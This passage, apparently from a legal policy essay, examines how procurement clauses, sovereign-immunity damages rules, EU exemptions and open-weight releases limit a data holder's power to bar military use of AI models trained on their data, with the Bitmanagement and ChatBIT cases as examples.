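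The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also affects the technical controls that data holders might use. Under the majority's reading, a hospital that held a model's decryption key, or could switch off its own module, would be a "person" able to deny a function of the product. If the product were part of a military information system, the Pentagon would have grounds to call this a supply chain risk and exclude the product. The data holder might welcome that, but the developer would have a strong reason not to build in such controls.

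No court has considered a data holder's restriction in this setting. The rulings concern a developer's own terms and its fitness as a supplier, and they don't cancel promises the developer has made to others. The outcome can also differ when the military holds the data. Ukraine can set conditions in the Brave1 Dataroom because developers want both its data and its purchase orders.

### The General Services Administration's clause

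The demand for "any lawful use" extends beyond the Pentagon. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing schemes used by agencies across the US government, including the armed forces. In March 2026 it proposed a standard clause for AI products. Under the draft, vendors would grant an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful government purpose, and the government's terms would override the vendors' own policies.

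Such a priority rule matters because AI companies usually publish their use restrictions in a separate policy that the contract refers to. If the policy forbids a use that the clause allows, the clause prevails. The vendor could not then treat that use as a breach or, if the licence were irrevocable, withdraw permission for it. A flow-down clause would fail in the same way. If a developer copied the photographer's ban into its policy and then signed the government's clause, the ban would not bind the agency.

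The word "lawful" gives the photographer little protection either, because it excludes only uses that break the law, such as an illegal wiretap. If the developer breaches its contract with her, the developer is at fault, but the breach does not by itself make the agency's use unlawful.

However, the clause could not release the developer from its promise to her, because she would not be a party to the government contract. A developer that had made both promises would have to break one unless it kept a separate model for government customers. Similarly, a reseller cannot validly grant the government broader rights than the developer gave it.

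GSA revised the draft in June 2026. In any version, the important points for a data holder are whether the government's terms still override a vendor's use policy and whether the vendor can refuse particular uses without losing the whole contract. If a final clause let vendors list restrictions in each order, a developer could openly pass on a data holder's ban, and the agency could decide whether to buy on those terms. If it kept the March rule, a developer bound by such a ban could not honestly sell the restricted model through GSA.

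### Money instead of an injunction

Copyright is the photographer's best chance of a claim against a stranger, but it is much weaker against the US government. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b), a copyright owner whose work the government infringes can sue only for money, in the Court of Federal Claims, and cannot get an injunction. The same rule protects a contractor that infringes while working for the government with its authorisation or consent. If a court decided that the drone's model contained a copy of her picture, she could claim compensation from the United States, but she couldn't stop the contractor from installing the model.

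*Bitmanagement v. United States* shows what such a claim may be worth. Bitmanagement, a German company, made software for viewing 3D scenes. It agreed that the US Navy could install the software widely as long as a tracking program limited how many people used it at once. The Navy installed it on hundreds of thousands of computers but did not use the tracking program properly. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the tracking was a condition of the Navy's licence, so the copying infringed copyright.

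This licence term was a condition rather than a promise, which is the kind data holders hope to have, and the company won on it. But in 2022 the Court of Federal Claims awarded it $154,400, well under a dollar per computer. Its original complaint had asked for nearly $600 million. The court based the award on the price the two sides would probably have agreed on for the Navy's actual use of the software. The appeals court upheld the amount in 2025.

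This way of calculating damages suits a company that wanted to sell more licences, but not a photographer who would have refused the military at any price, because the court would imagine a bargain that she would never have made. In effect, the government can use her work and pay for it afterwards, and the fee for one aerial picture among millions would probably be tiny.

Section 1498 covers copyright infringement, not the developer's separate promise to the photographer. She could still seek an injunction against the developer, but a judge would weigh the public interest before granting it. The government could argue that the order would disrupt national defence. The government might also refuse to disclose how it uses the model, which would make a breach hard to prove.

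### Exemptions in European law

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, so it can cover a private defence contractor as well as an army. A vehicle-recognition system sold only for use in military drones would be exempt, but if the developer also sold it to traffic authorities, the Act could apply to the civilian product.

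The exemption barely weakens a data holder's ability to enforce a ban, because the Act does not let her choose who may use a model. But it limits proposals that build on the Act, such as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's register of models' purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a register run by the EU would probably have no authority over an army's use of a model, even if it could restrict the civilian company that sold it.

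Data protection law has a similar limit. The GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and it lets member states restrict people's rights where necessary and proportionate for defence. National law may still regulate what an army does with personal data. The UK, for instance, has its own data protection act, with exemptions for national security and defence.

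These exemptions do not automatically cover a private company that supplies an army. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when governments required telecoms companies to retain data or pass it to security agencies, because the companies themselves were processing the data. By the same reasoning, a hospital that sold a depression detector to an army would still have to comply with the GDPR if the weights contained patients' data. Patients therefore have their best opportunity to object before the sale.

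### Open weights and foreign armies

A foreign army can download an open-weight model and use it without negotiating with anyone. In November 2024, news reports described research papers by Chinese scientists, some of them at People's Liberation Army institutes, who had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion weights. The researchers trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to build ChatBIT, a system meant to process intelligence and answer questions that arise in military decisions. The papers did not show that the army had put it into service.

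Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It also said that a single outdated model mattered little given how much China was investing in AI. Meta could do little else, since the researchers already had the weights. A lawsuit against a foreign army would probably have failed, because states are generally immune from foreign courts for the acts of their armed forces.

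A few days later, Meta announced that it would allow US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and it extended the offer to some allied countries. Meta had set the ban itself, so it could exempt the armies it wanted to help. People whose writing or pictures had helped train Llama had no say, even if the published ban had reassured them. The ban still formally applied to the Chinese researchers, who had already ignored it.

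A data holder could have prevented this change of policy only through a contract that limited Meta's right to grant exceptions, and that contract would not have restrained the Chinese researchers. A developer can keep a model from a foreign army only by withholding the weights and controlling who gets access. Even then, the developer may sell the model to a company that serves armed forces, as Niantic Spatial's partnership with Vantor illustrates. A government can add export controls, but it will use them to serve its own security policy, which may favour the military uses that the data holder wanted to forbid.
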